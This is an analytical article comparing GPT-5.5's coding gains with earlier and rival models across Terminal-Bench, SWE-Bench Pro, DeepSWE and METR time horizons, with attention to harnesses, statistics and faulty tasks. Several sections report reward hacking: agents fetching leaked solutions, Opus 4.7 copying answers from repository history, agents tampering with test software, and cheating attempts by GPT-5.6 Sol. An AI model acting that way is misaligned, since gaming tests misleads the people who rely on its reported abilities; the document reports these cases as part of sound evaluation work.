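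People who used GPT-5.4 noticed a bigger difference than the programming scores suggest. The reviewer in Interconnects' *GPT 5.4 is a big step for Codex* had repeatedly given up on OpenAI's earlier agents because of small failures. For example, GPT-5.2-Codex would fail at an operation in git, the standard program for tracking changes to code, and leave the reviewer to undo the damage. Those failures stopped with GPT-5.4. Much of the reviewer's work was data analysis, file management and converting media. These tasks fall between programming and ordinary computer use, and tests of code repair hardly cover them. The reviewer concluded that GPT-5.4 added general usability to the strong software skills of GPT-5.3-Codex, though it still tended to drop items when one message contained several tasks. This is one person's experience, and OpenAI was improving the harness at the same time, but it fits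 the reason OpenAI gave for combining the skills.

### The cost of using a general model for code

Someone who only wants to fix code benefits little from a model that makes better slide decks, but may have to pay more for it. GPT-5.4 costs $2.50 per million input tokens, 43% more than GPT-5.3-Codex, and $15 per million output tokens, 7% more.

The total bill can rise by more than that. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, runs ten benchmarks on each model and records the cost. According to *GPT-5.4’s Higher Performance, Higher Price*, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 54 points for $1,650, and GPT-5.4 scored 57 points for $2,950. The article attributes the second result to GPT-5.4 Pro, but Pro's prices are twelve times higher, so the result almost certainly belongs to the standard model. The cost rose by 79%, while neither token price rose by more than 43%, so GPT-5.4 must have used more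 tokens or a larger share of output tokens, which are more expensive.

Most of the ten benchmarks test something other than programming, so that result doesn't settle what programming costs. But it does qualify OpenAI's description of GPT-5.4 as its most token-efficient reasoning model, which OpenAI supported by comparing it with GPT-5.2. A customer moving from GPT-5.3-Codex could not assume that lower token use would make up for the higher price.

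General agents also tend to have more tools, which adds to the cost. Harnesses used to put the full description of every tool into the prompt, which could add tens of thousands of tokens to each request. With GPT-5.4, OpenAI introduced tool search, which gives the model a short list of tools and lets it look up a description when it needs one. On 250 tasks with 36 collections of tools connected, this reduced total token use by 47% with no loss of accuracy. An agent that only edits files and runs commands has few tools, so it would save much less.

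OpenAI's evidence favours the general model on speed. It estimated that GPT-5.4 matches or beats GPT-5.3-Codex on SWE-Bench Pro with less waiting at every level of reasoning effort. The estimate comes from a simulation based on how the models behave in use, and OpenAI cautioned that real waiting times vary widely. It kept a smaller specialist model, Spark, for the quickest edits. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.4 Thinking and Pro combining coding, reasoning, and computer use* judged the coding gains modest and saw the real advantage for programmers in a new fast mode, which produces tokens up to 1.5 times as quickly. That mode runs the same model faster, so the speedup doesn't come from merging the coding and general models.

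### What other developers chose

A year and a half earlier, in September 2024, the Chinese developer DeepSeek had combined its general chat model and its coding model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2, into DeepSeek-V2.5. Customers could use the new model under either of the old names. DeepSeek reported that the merged model improved on two programming tests but scored slightly below the old coding model on two others. OpenAI's results in 2026 were similar, with programming performance roughly unchanged overall and slightly worse in one place.

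Alibaba kept a separate coding line for longer, releasing Qwen3-Coder for agentic coding in July 2025 although it already had general Qwen3 models. Anthropic sells programmers its general Claude models, which have competed with OpenAI's best throughout. In OpenAI's April 2026 comparison, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 64.3% on SWE-Bench Pro and GPT-5.5 scored 58.6%, so an AI company evidently doesn't need a separate coding model to do well at code repair. Anthropic has never released a coding version of Opus 4.7, so we can't tell from this comparison whether one would have scored higher.

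### Why the merger doesn't explain GPT-5.5's gains

GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 are both merged models, so the merger alone cannot explain the difference between them. Its direct effects should have appeared one version earlier, when GPT-5.4 replaced GPT-5.3-Codex. The Terminal-Bench score fell by 2.2 points with that change, then rose by 7.6 points, to 82.7%, with GPT-5.5.

A much larger change between those two versions was the base model. Before the release, Brockman told Kantrowitz about a model with the internal name Spud: "I think of Spud as a new base, as a new pretrain." He said it drew on about two years of research. On 23 April, in Big Technology Podcast's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman on GPT-5.5 “Spud,” AI Model Moats* (2026), he confirmed that GPT-5.5 was Spud. Together, the two interviews are first-hand evidence that OpenAI built GPT-5.5 on a newly trained base model, though the company's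 launch announcement doesn't mention one.

The models' knowledge cutoffs, the dates their training data ends, fit his account. GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 share a cutoff of 31 August 2025, while OpenAI's *GPT-5.5* gives 1 December 2025 for GPT-5.5. This is only weak support, because a developer can also get a later cutoff by training an old base model on newer text.

The Next Web went further and called GPT-5.5 OpenAI's first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5, without naming a source. Brockman's remarks don't establish that. He also credited better base models with much of the jump in coding ability in December 2025, months before GPT-5.5, which suggests that OpenAI had already improved its pre-training at least once since GPT-4.5.

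The new base model doesn't account for all of GPT-5.5's gains. On the podcast, Kantrowitz suggested that they came from a lot of reinforcement learning on specific tasks. Brockman disagreed and listed pre-training, a middle stage of training, reinforcement learning, data collection and the way the model connects to the outside world. He compared the process to building a car, where a better engine is little use if the other parts don't match it. He had told Kantrowitz earlier that improvements at different stages multiply, because a better base model learns faster from practice and makes fewer mistakes along the way.

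If the effects of the stages multiply, it may not be possible to divide the gain between them. The combined training that OpenAI introduced with GPT-5.4 might have helped only on a stronger base model, or the stronger base might have improved a separate GPT-5.5-Codex just as much. OpenAI could find out by training such a model and comparing it with GPT-5.5, but it has published no such experiment.

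## How much better is GPT-5.5 at command-line work?

OpenAI reported in April 2026 that GPT-5.5 completed 82.7% of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that an agent does by typing commands. That is about seven more tasks than GPT-5.4 completed and five more than GPT-5.3-Codex. Other testers who ran the three models in the same harness also found GPT-5.5 ahead, but its lead ranged from 4 to 23 points, depending mostly on which harness they used.

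### How Terminal-Bench works

Terminal-Bench, a joint project of Stanford University and the Laude Institute, first came out in May 2025, and most leading AI companies soon used it. Merrill and Shaw (2025), in *Introducing Terminal-Bench 2.0 and Harbor*, explain that they replaced it that November because models were improving and some tasks were unreliable. One task required downloading a YouTube video, and YouTube changed its bot defences so often that a solution could work one day and fail the next. For version 2.0, people and language models checked every task. The organisers also dropped the easier tasks, aiming to keep the best models of the time scoring below 50%, according to *Terminal-Bench 2.0*, a page by Snorkel AI, a data company that contributed some of the tasks.

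The 89 tasks fall into 16 categories. Software engineering has 26, system administration has nine, and scientific computing, security and data science have eight each. The organisers rate four tasks as easy, 55 as medium and 30 as hard. One task is to compile the graphics program POV-Ray from its source code, and another is to get a script past a filter that strips JavaScript out of web pages.

Each task has a written instruction, a Docker container, a set of tests and a reference solution, according to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026). The container is an isolated environment with its own files and programs, so an agent can break things without affecting other tasks. The reference solution, written by a person, shows one way to do the task. The tests check only the container's final state, so the agent can use any method.

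Testers can run a model in Codex CLI or in Anthropic's equivalent harness, Claude Code. The organisers also supply a plain harness, Terminus 2, that works with any model. It sends keystrokes to a terminal session that stays open throughout the task. Because the harness affects the score, the benchmark reports a separate result for each combination of model and harness. Epoch AI's *Terminal-Bench* notes that some harnesses also set the model's reasoning effort in ways a tester can't correct.

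Every task also has a time limit measured in real time, so a model that thinks longer or runs on slower servers gets fewer steps.

### From instruction to verdict

Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), a results page from an independent testing company, gives an example task. The agent has to train a text classifier on a folder of Yelp reviews with the fastText library and save it as /app/model.bin. The model must be smaller than 150 MB and correctly label at least 62% of a private set of similar reviews. The agent has one hour, one processor core and 4 GB of memory.

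A sensible agent would start by listing the folder's files and printing a few lines to see how they store the reviews and their labels. It would then write a short script to convert the data to the format fastText expects. Since it can't see the private reviews, it would set aside some of its own data, train a first model on the rest, and use the set-aside data to estimate the model's accuracy.

The size limit makes this harder. FastText usually classifies better when it uses pairs of neighbouring words, but by default it stores them in a table with two million slots, each holding 100 four-byte numbers. The table takes up 800 MB, more than five times the limit. The agent has to notice the problem, shrink the table or compress the trained model, and check that the accuracy is still high enough. Each new attempt uses up part of the hour.

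Once the agent has finished, the benchmark software runs tests on the result. Lacoste points out in *Terminal-Bench 2* that the agent never sees these tests. According to Vals AI, a model must pass all of a task's tests to get any credit. An agent whose 140 MB classifier labels 61% of the reviews correctly would therefore get no credit.

### The scores that OpenAI and Anthropic reported

OpenAI compared GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The table below adds GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI tested earlier, and Claude Mythos Preview, whose score comes from Anthropic.

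| Model | Score | Equivalent in tasks | GPT-5.5's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 82.7% | 73.6 | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 82.0% | 73.0 | 0.7 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 77.3% | 68.8 | 5.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.1% | 66.8 | 7.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69.4% | 61.8 | 13.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.5% | 61.0 | 14.2 |

OpenAI's announcement compares GPT-5.5 only with GPT-5.4, which had scored slightly below GPT-5.3-Codex, the coding model it replaced. GPT-5.5 scores 5.4 points higher than GPT-5.3-Codex, which is the relevant gain for programmers who had stayed with that model.

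OpenAI ran its models at xhigh effort in a research environment, without naming the harness, and warned that their output might differ slightly from ChatGPT's in some cases. Anthropic ran Mythos Preview in Terminus 2 through the same servers its customers use, because slower servers lower the score. Anthropic called its comparison with GPT-5.4 inexact because OpenAI had used a specialised harness for that model. The comparison with GPT-5.5 is probably inexact too, so the near-tie with Mythos Preview doesn't establish which model is better.

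### How much of the gain could be luck?

If a model runs once on n tasks and solves a fraction p of them, the standard error of its score is √(p(1−p)/n), treating the tasks as a random sample of command-line work. For GPT-5.5, with p = 0.827 and n = 89, that is 4.0 points. For GPT-5.4 it is 4.6. The standard error of the difference is √(4.0² + 4.6²), or about 6.1 points, so a gap has to be about 12 points to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level. If each score came from a single run, GPT-5.5's leads over Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro would be barely significant, and its leads over the two older OpenAI models would not be significant.

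But OpenAI probably averaged several runs. A single run of the 89 tasks can't produce GPT-5.5's score of 82.7%, because 73 successes would be 82.0% and 74 would be 83.1%. Two, three or four full runs can't produce it either, but five can, with 368 successes in 445 attempts. The scores for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3-Codex also fit five runs, and Terminal-Bench's leaderboard uses five attempts per task.

Averaging helps because an agent can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* reports that, across 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified, single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run. Terminal-Bench has far fewer tasks, so its single-run scores could easily vary more.

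On the public leaderboard, GPT-5.5's score in Codex CLI has a 95% margin of error of plus or minus 2.2 points. If OpenAI's averages have similar margins, the margin for the difference between two of them is about 3.1 points. GPT-5.5's leads over its predecessors, 5.4 and 7.6 points, are both larger than that, so it was very likely better than they were at these 89 tasks under OpenAI's conditions. Its 0.7-point lead over Mythos Preview is well within the margin.

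Repeating the same tasks doesn't show how the models would do on different ones. The 6-point standard error is a better guide to that, though it is probably somewhat too large. The models attempted the same tasks and tend to do poorly on the same ones, so the difference between their scores varies less than the scores themselves. Calculating the excess would require each model's results on each task.

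### Results from other testers

Outside testers have run all three OpenAI models in Codex CLI and in Terminus 2. The table includes results for Terminal-Bench 2.1, a corrected version from May 2026. The figures come from Vals AI, Terminal-Bench, the public leaderboard and Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1*.

| Version and harness | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, Codex CLI | 82.2% | 76.0% | 73.3% |
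| 2.0, Terminus 2 (Vals AI) | 73.2% | 58.4% | 64.0% |
| 2.1, Codex CLI | 83.4% | 77.3% | 79.1% |
| 2.1, Terminus 2 | 78.2% | 54.8% | 68.5% |

With the Codex CLI, GPT-5.5 scored within a point of OpenAI's figure on version 2.0 and led GPT-5.4 by about 6 points on both versions. This is the most relevant comparison for people who use the Codex agent, and it suggests that the 7.6-point lead OpenAI reported is slightly high but roughly right.

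GPT-5.5's lead over GPT-5.4 is much larger in Terminus 2, at 15 and 23 points, because GPT-5.4 did so badly there, probably because it ran out of time. *Benchmarks as Software*, by Buchanan, Linderman and Re, found that moving an OpenAI model from the Codex harness to Terminus 2 could lower its score by up to 29.9 points on version 2.1, and that a larger budget for each task closed the gap. The paper concluded that the models could do the work but ran out of time. It isn't clear why GPT-5.5 lost less. It wasn't simply faster, since it averaged 38 minutes per task in Vals AI's run of version 2.0, compared with 17 for GPT-5.4.

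GPT-5.5's lead over its competitors is less certain than OpenAI's table suggests. When Vals AI ran the models on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with the Terminus 2 harness, GPT-5.5 was 4.7 points ahead of Opus 4.7 and 5.8 ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro, less than half the leads in OpenAI's comparison. In Terminal-Bench's own runs of version 2.1 with the same harness, the leads were 12.1 and 7.9 points.

Some entrants on the public leaderboard got much higher scores from the competing models by building their own harnesses. Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reached 80.2% this way, two points behind GPT-5.5 in Codex CLI. For Opus 4.7, that is nearly 11 points above the score in OpenAI's table, a larger gain than the one from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 also improved with a custom harness, reaching 84.7%. These gains may not carry over to other work, because developers can tune a harness to a public benchmark.

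Two outside results are far lower. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 completed 21 of 36 tasks (58.3%) using an unmodified Terminus 2. The researchers chose the 36 tasks to match the difficulty of the full set, but with so few tasks the standard error is about 8 percentage points.

The other comes from Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026), where GPT-5.5 scored 57.3% in the Codex harness and 76.4% in Terminus 2, the reverse of what Terminal-Bench found. Vals AI doesn't explain the difference. Its Codex runs averaged less than three and a half minutes, about half as long as its Terminus 2 runs, so they may have used a lower effort setting. Terminal-Bench's 83.4% seems more reliable because it agrees with OpenAI's and the public leaderboard's results for version 2.0.

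### Time limits and faulty tasks

Anthropic said the time limits on version 2.0 were too strict for models that reason at length, and could hide improvements. It ran Mythos Preview again with an early set of the 2.1 corrections and four hours per task, roughly four times the usual limit. The score rose from 82% to 92.1%. GPT-5.4's score, in Codex CLI, rose from 68.3% to 75.3%. Anthropic changed the tasks and the limits together, so these results don't separate the two effects. They do suggest that Mythos Preview could finish many more tasks than its standard score indicates. Without a run of GPT-5.5 under the same conditions, we can't tell whether it would still have matched Mythos Preview.

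GPT-5.5 also ran into time limits. On 25 April a developer switched a project's nightly Terminal-Bench runs to the new model but had to use high effort because runs at xhigh were timing out (ibetitsmike, 2026, *bench*). OpenAI got its 82.7% at xhigh, so a developer with slower access to the model might have to choose between using that setting and finishing on time.

GPT-5.4's scores on the same test also vary between laboratories. Anthropic's standard result in Codex CLI was 68.3%, while Snorkel AI lists 76.0% for the same model and harness on version 2.0. That 7.7-point difference is as large as the gain OpenAI reported for GPT-5.5. The computers that run the containers can account for part of it. Anthropic investigated why its scores didn't match the official leaderboard, and according to ZenML's summary, small infrastructure choices can move a score by several points.

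Terminal-Bench (2026) reported correcting faults in 28 of the 89 tasks for version 2.1. Nine relied on online resources that had since changed. Eight allowed too little time, memory or processing power for at least one valid solution to finish reliably. Others had instructions that didn't match their tests. In one, the agent had to write a database query in PostgreSQL, but the tests checked for the output of a different system, Spark SQL, so an agent that followed the instructions could fail.

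The corrections raised some scores by as much as 12 points but hardly changed the order of the models. Buchanan and colleagues compared 19 agents on the two versions and found a rank correlation of 0.958, where 1 would mean an identical order. In Codex CLI, GPT-5.5 gained about one point and GPT-5.3-Codex gained nearly six, which cut GPT-5.5's lead from 8.9 points to 4.3. Part of the original lead came from GPT-5.5 doing better on tasks that were broken or had too few resources.

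Another criticism, made in *TerminalWorld* (2026), is that tasks in benchmarks of this kind often differ from developers' real work, so a high score may be a poor measure of how well a model does routine terminal jobs. Its authors have a reason to stress the problem, because the paper presents a rival benchmark, but the point is reasonable, since few programmers spend much of their week compiling old graphics software or bypassing web filters.

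### Leaked answers and cheating

The tasks and their reference solutions are public, and agents can use the internet during the test, so some have found the answers online. Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard integrity update* calls this reward hacking. It uses "cheating" only for cases where the people who submit an agent alter the benchmark or give the agent information about particular tasks. The update describes examples of both. One entrant stored encrypted solutions inside its agent. Another uploaded the test files with its harness, which the company said was an accident. A third company's harness downloaded solutions and put them in the notes the agent worked from.

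The organisers removed the first two entries and set the third's affected results to zero. They now require a full record of every successful attempt and use an AI model to look for signs of reward hacking. The cases the organisers describe involve agents from outside companies, so these cases cast doubt on parts of the public leaderboard but are not evidence against OpenAI's own figures.

GPT-5.5 had more opportunity than its predecessors to learn the answers during training. Terminal-Bench 2.0 came out on 7 November 2025, after the knowledge cutoff of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3-Codex but before GPT-5.5's. GPT-5.5 could therefore have been trained on the new tasks and their solutions, while the older models could have been trained only on those carried over from the first version. The benchmark came out only three and a half weeks before GPT-5.5's cutoff, and there is no direct evidence that the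 solutions got into the training data. Still, the possibility is a reason to give more weight to tests whose answers weren't public at the time.

### Where the benchmark stands now

GPT-5.5's score is no longer near the top. In Vals AI's runs of version 2.1, as of 1 October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 87.6%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 87.3% and GPT-5.6 Sol with 85.8%. GPT-5.5 scored 76.4% in the same harness. Vals AI has stopped testing new models on either version. It said it dropped 2.0 because of saturation, which means the best models solve nearly every task, so their scores don't separate them well.

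Terminal-Bench 3.0 replaced the old set with 74 harder tasks. The best model in its launch results, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 34.4% of them. The older versions could understate differences between strong models. Claude Fable 5 led Claude Opus 4.8 by 4.9 points on version 2.1 and by 12.7 on 3.0, according to Terminal-Bench. GPT-5.5's lead over GPT-5.4 might also have grown on harder tasks, but the launch results include neither model.

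The organisers also changed the benchmark to make cheating harder. They tell agents not to look up solutions, which they found surprisingly effective, and they run the tests in a separate container from the agent.

Version 4.0 of Terminal-Bench addressed the complaints about time by giving every task a limit of eight hours, which the leading models rarely or never reach. It also fixed 19 tasks and removed eight, including two with public solutions, leaving 66. Artificial Analysis, whose index included a set called Terminal-Bench Hard when GPT-5.5 came out, now tests models on version 4.0. Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark* puts Kimi K3.1 Pro first with 67.2%, ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon with 65.2% and GPT-6.2 Astra with 64.1%. The organisers' instructions already use version 4.1, which keeps the 66 tasks but updates the tests that grade them.

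## Do the coding gains show up in other tests?

GPT-5.5 also beat GPT-5.4 on four other coding tests, by margins ranging from 0.9 points on SWE-Bench Pro to 14 on DeepSWE. In both of these tests, a model has to change the code of real projects. DeepSWE requires changes about six times as long, and neither model could have seen its answers in training, so its result is better evidence that GPT-5.5 improved.

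### How SWE-Bench Pro works

Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), at the data company Scale AI, built each task in *SWE-Bench Pro* from two consecutive versions of a real project's repository, one from before programmers fixed a bug or added a feature and one from after. The model starts with the earlier version and a written description of the change. The later version supplies the tests and a reference solution, neither of which the model should see.

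The model's change has to pass two groups of tests. The first group fails on the old code, so passing it shows that the change does its job. The second group passed before the change and checks that the model hasn't broken anything else.

Programmers' notes on their own changes are often too brief for an outsider to work from, so people rewrote the descriptions and added lists of requirements. If the tests call a new function by name, the description gives that name, because a correct solution that used a different one would fail. The benchmark therefore mostly measures how well a model carries out a detailed specification, and hardly tests whether the model can work out what a vague request means.

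Deng and colleagues left out tasks that need ten or fewer changed lines, and the reference solutions average 107 lines across four files. In the older SWE-bench Verified, 161 of the 500 tasks need only one or two changed lines.

The full benchmark has 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories. AI companies usually report results on the 731 public tasks, which come from 11 open-source projects. Scale AI keeps another 858 private to check later whether models do suspiciously well on the public ones. The remaining 276 come from start-ups' own code. In September 2025, GPT-5 at high effort solved 41.8% of the public tasks but only 15.7% of the start-up tasks. The start-ups' code may simply be harder to work with, but a company shouldn't expect a public score to carry over to its own repositories.

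### A gain of six or seven tasks

OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 solved 58.6% of the public tasks, compared with 57.7% for GPT-5.4, 64.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 54.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. AI Stats, which collects published scores, also lists 58.4% for GLM 5.1, an open-weight Chinese model, and 77.8% for Claude Mythos Preview.

GPT-5.5's gain over GPT-5.4 comes to six or seven of the test's 731 tasks. Each score has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so two models need to be about 5 points apart for the difference to be statistically significant. The test therefore shows no significant difference between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4. Opus 4.7's 5.7-point lead over GPT-5.5 is just large enough to be significant, provided the two companies tested their models under similar conditions.

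SWE-Bench Pro scores depend heavily on how the test is run. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the research nonprofit Center for AI Safety (CAIS), reports that GPT-5.4 at xhigh effort scored 50.5% in the plain Terminus 2 harness and 54.7% in Codex CLI, OpenAI's own harness. OpenAI had reported 57.7%. The difference between the two harnesses was more than four times GPT-5.5's gain, and even the Codex CLI score was three points below OpenAI's figure. Claude Opus 4.6, by contrast, scored 56.7% in Terminus 2, higher than the 53.4% Anthropic had reported.

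### Did models remember or copy the answers?

Scale AI chose open-source projects with copyleft licences, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to share its source code. It expected the legal risk to keep such code out of AI companies' training data, but a licence can't guarantee that.

When Anthropic released Opus 4.7, it said its checks had flagged some problems in its SWE-bench tests as possibly memorised, but that the model's improvement over Opus 4.6 held up without them. ddxgz's *Incomparable SWE-bench Pro Scores* objects that Anthropic neither identified the flagged problems nor gave a score that excluded them, and concludes that nobody can compare Opus 4.7's 64.3% with GPT-5.5's 58.6%. The objection is fair, because Anthropic's check compared one Claude model with another and so doesn't show how much of the lead over GPT-5.5 came from memorisation.

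Some Claude runs also copied the answer during the test. SWE-Bench Pro's containers include each project's full history, which contains the reference solution. VentureBeat reported that Datacurve, a start-up that has since published a rival benchmark, reviewed a sample of runs and found that Opus 4.7 looked up the solution in more than 12% of them. Those runs made up about 18% of the model's passes. Datacurve found no such lookups by GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5.

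Taking away 18% of Opus 4.7's passes would cut its score from 64.3% to about 53%, below GPT-5.5. But that assumes Anthropic left the history in place when it ran the test, and that Opus could not have solved any of those tasks without copying. When CAIS hid the history and blocked access to GitHub, Opus 4.6 still beat GPT-5.4 by six points, with both models in the same harness. Copying probably doesn't explain all of Claude's lead, although the size of that lead without copying is unclear.

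GPT-5.5 scored less than a point higher than GPT-5.4 on SWE-Bench Pro, and memorization is a poor explanation for so small a gap. The benchmark came out after GPT-5.4's knowledge cutoff but before GPT-5.5's, so GPT-5.5 had the better chance to learn the answers in training, and memorization would more likely have widened the gap.

### Broken tasks

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified. It had audited the tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected working solutions. It encouraged other developers to switch to SWE-Bench Pro, and then audited that too. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks are broken.

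An automatic filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. Agents based on Codex then examined each one, a researcher made the final decision, and this review classed 200 tasks as broken. A separate review, in which five experienced engineers checked every task, classed 249 as broken. In one case, the description showed an entry in a table of contents with one leading space, but the tests expected two, so a model that followed the instructions exactly would fail.

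Other tests check too little, so incomplete work can pass. This was the fault the engineers chose most often for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks. In nearly 25% of tasks, the main risk is instead that a correct solution will fail. A model that failed all of those and solved everything else would score about 75%, but OpenAI reports that the best score is 80.3%. At least one model must therefore have passed some tests that require things the task descriptions omit or contradict. It may have guessed or memorized what the original programmers did.

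OpenAI had a motive to criticise a benchmark on which its models trailed Anthropic's. In April, OpenAI reported GPT-5.5's score on the benchmark, before withdrawing its recommendation of the test. But Datacurve independently found serious grading errors in the same test, so OpenAI isn't the only source of the criticism.

### Expert-SWE, OpenAI's private test

Expert-SWE consists of much longer tasks. OpenAI estimates that the median task would take a person 20 hours. GPT-5.5 completed 73.1% and GPT-5.4 completed 68.5%, so the newer model failed about 15% less often. On SWE-Bench Pro, it failed only 2% less often.

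Outsiders can't check whether the time estimates are realistic, whether the tests grade fairly, or how closely the tasks resemble the ones OpenAI uses in training. OpenAI would need roughly 750 independent attempts per model for a gap of 4.6 points to be statistically significant, and its announcement doesn't give the number of tasks or attempts. On its own, the result is weak evidence that GPT-5.5 improved more on long jobs than on short ones.

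### DeepSWE

Datacurve published the DeepSWE benchmark in late May 2026. Its 113 tasks cover 91 open-source projects in five programming languages. According to Epoch AI's description, the authors wrote the tasks themselves instead of taking them from past changes to the projects, and never submitted the solutions to the projects. The answers were therefore not online for a model to learn. The tests check what the finished program does, not how its code is arranged. Each model attempts the full set four times, without internet access, in the same simple harness, mini-SWE-agent.

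The reference solutions average 668 lines across seven files. The instructions are less than half as long as SWE-Bench Pro's, so the model has to write more code with less direction. VentureBeat reports that GPT-5.5 solved 70% of the tasks, GPT-5.4 56% and Opus 4.7 54%.

The 14-point gain is statistically significant even if each model attempted each task only once, in which case the gap would need to be about 12.5 points. GPT-5.5 also scored 16 points higher than Opus 4.7, which had beaten it on SWE-Bench Pro. GPT-5.5's other coding gains over GPT-5.4 are smaller or harder for outsiders to check.

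GPT-5.5 got its 70% at xhigh effort and scored 62% at high effort, one step lower. Datacurve later tightened the grading so that an agent could no longer pass by tampering with the test software. In *DeepSWE v1.1*, GPT-5.5 fell to 67% at xhigh and rose to 64% at high. The order of the leading models stayed the same.

Datacurve also had an AI model re-grade a sample of attempts on 30 tasks from each benchmark. It found that SWE-Bench Pro's tests rejected correct solutions 24% of the time and accepted wrong ones 8.5% of the time. For DeepSWE the rates were 1.1% and 0.3%.

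Grading errors make models look more alike than they are. If a model really solves a share s of the tasks, its expected score with SWE-Bench Pro's error rates is 0.76s + 0.085(1 − s), or 0.085 + 0.675s. A true lead of 14 points would appear as about 9.5. VentureBeat adds the two rates to get a total error of 32%, which would be right only if both were shares of all attempts. In that case, a 14-point lead would shrink to perhaps five or six. Either way, the lead would still be far larger than 0.9 points, so grading errors can't explain the whole difference between the two benchmarks unless they hurt GPT-5.5 more than GPT-5.4.

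Datacurve has a commercial interest in its benchmark, DeepSWE, and sometimes overstates its case. For example, it describes SWE-Bench Pro's tasks as single-file changes, although their reference solutions average four files. DeepSWE also includes few tasks about refactoring or finding the source of a bug, and none in Java or C++. But Datacurve published the tasks, the harness and a record of every attempt, so others can check its results in a way they can't with Expert-SWE.

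### Other independent results

Vals AI ran the models on the older SWE-bench Verified tasks, also in mini-SWE-agent. GPT-5.5 scored 82.6% and Opus 4.7 scored 82.0%. GPT-5.4 at xhigh effort ranked below a model with 78.8%, so GPT-5.5 gained at least 3.8 points. The comparison is fair because the models used the same harness, but OpenAI had already found that memorised answers and faulty tests affected the benchmark.

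SWE-rebench tries to avoid memorised answers by regularly collecting new bug reports. Its February 2026 round used reports filed in 46 repositories between 2 January and 1 March, after the training data of both GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 ends. According to AI Productivity, GPT-5.4 at medium effort solved 62.8% of the tasks, slightly less than GPT-5.2 at the same effort (64.4%) and Claude Opus 4.6 (65.3%). In a later round, GPT-5.5 solved more tasks than Claude Opus 4.8, according to TheWinCentral. That is a good result against a newer Claude model than the one in OpenAI's comparison, but it doesn't measure the gain over GPT-5.4, because the tasks change from round to round.

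Artificial Analysis combines several kinds of work in its Coding Agent Index, which scores each model together with its harness and settings. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* describes three equally weighted parts in the current version:

- FrontierCode-AA 2.0 has 132 changes to open-source projects, and the graders judge whether a project's maintainer would accept the result. An attempt that fails an essential check gets nothing, and any other attempt gets between 70% and 100%.
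- Terminal-Bench 4.1 covers command-line work.
- SWE-Atlas-QnA-AA asks 124 questions about how the code in a repository works. An answer has to satisfy every item on a checklist to count.

The first version of the index appeared in May 2026, the month after GPT-5.5, and used a hard selection of SWE-Bench Pro tasks where it now uses FrontierCode. Tech Jacks Solutions reported scores of 66 for Opus 4.7 at max effort and 65 for GPT-5.5 at xhigh. In June Artificial Analysis replaced the SWE-Bench Pro part with DeepSWE. GPT-5.5 led Opus 4.7 by 16 points on DeepSWE in Datacurve's runs, and a lead of that size in one of three equal parts adds more than five points to the overall index. The substitution alone could have moved GPT-5.5 from a narrow second place to a clear first.

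Artificial Analysis has revised the index six more times since then. Its *Coding Agent Benchmarks* advises comparing scores only within one set of tests, so an index score from May is of little use for comparing GPT-5.5 with the models listed today.

### How long a job can GPT-5.5 finish?

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's "time horizon" is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals to do most of the tasks, averages the times of their successful attempts, and then runs the model six times on each task.

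It fits a curve to the results. In a simple form, the chance of success on a task that takes a person t hours is 1/(1 + (t/h)^b), where h is the time horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so a model with a ten-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that takes a person ten hours. The model doesn't necessarily work for ten hours, because models usually finish such tasks much faster than people do.

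METR published estimates for GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4, but in May 2026 it listed GPT-5.5 among recent models without one. An estimate might not have been very informative, because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable. The Decoder noted that only five of METR's 228 tasks are that long.

By the next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate had come to depend heavily on how cheating attempts were counted. METR (2026) estimated the model's horizon at 11.3 hours if those attempts counted as failures, 71 hours if they were left out, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. The 95% range for the lowest estimate was 5 to 40 hours, and METR did not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement.

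These figures also make Expert-SWE's hours look too high. If GPT-5.5 completes 73% of jobs with a median length of 20 hours, its horizon on those jobs should be longer than 20 hours. Yet METR's standard method gave a newer model a horizon of a little over 11 hours. Both results could be right, because the tasks differ and the uncertainty is large. But METR timed people at work for most of its tasks, whereas OpenAI estimated its figure, so the Expert-SWE result doesn't prove that GPT-5.5 can usually complete 20-hour programming jobs.

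### Trials on people's own code

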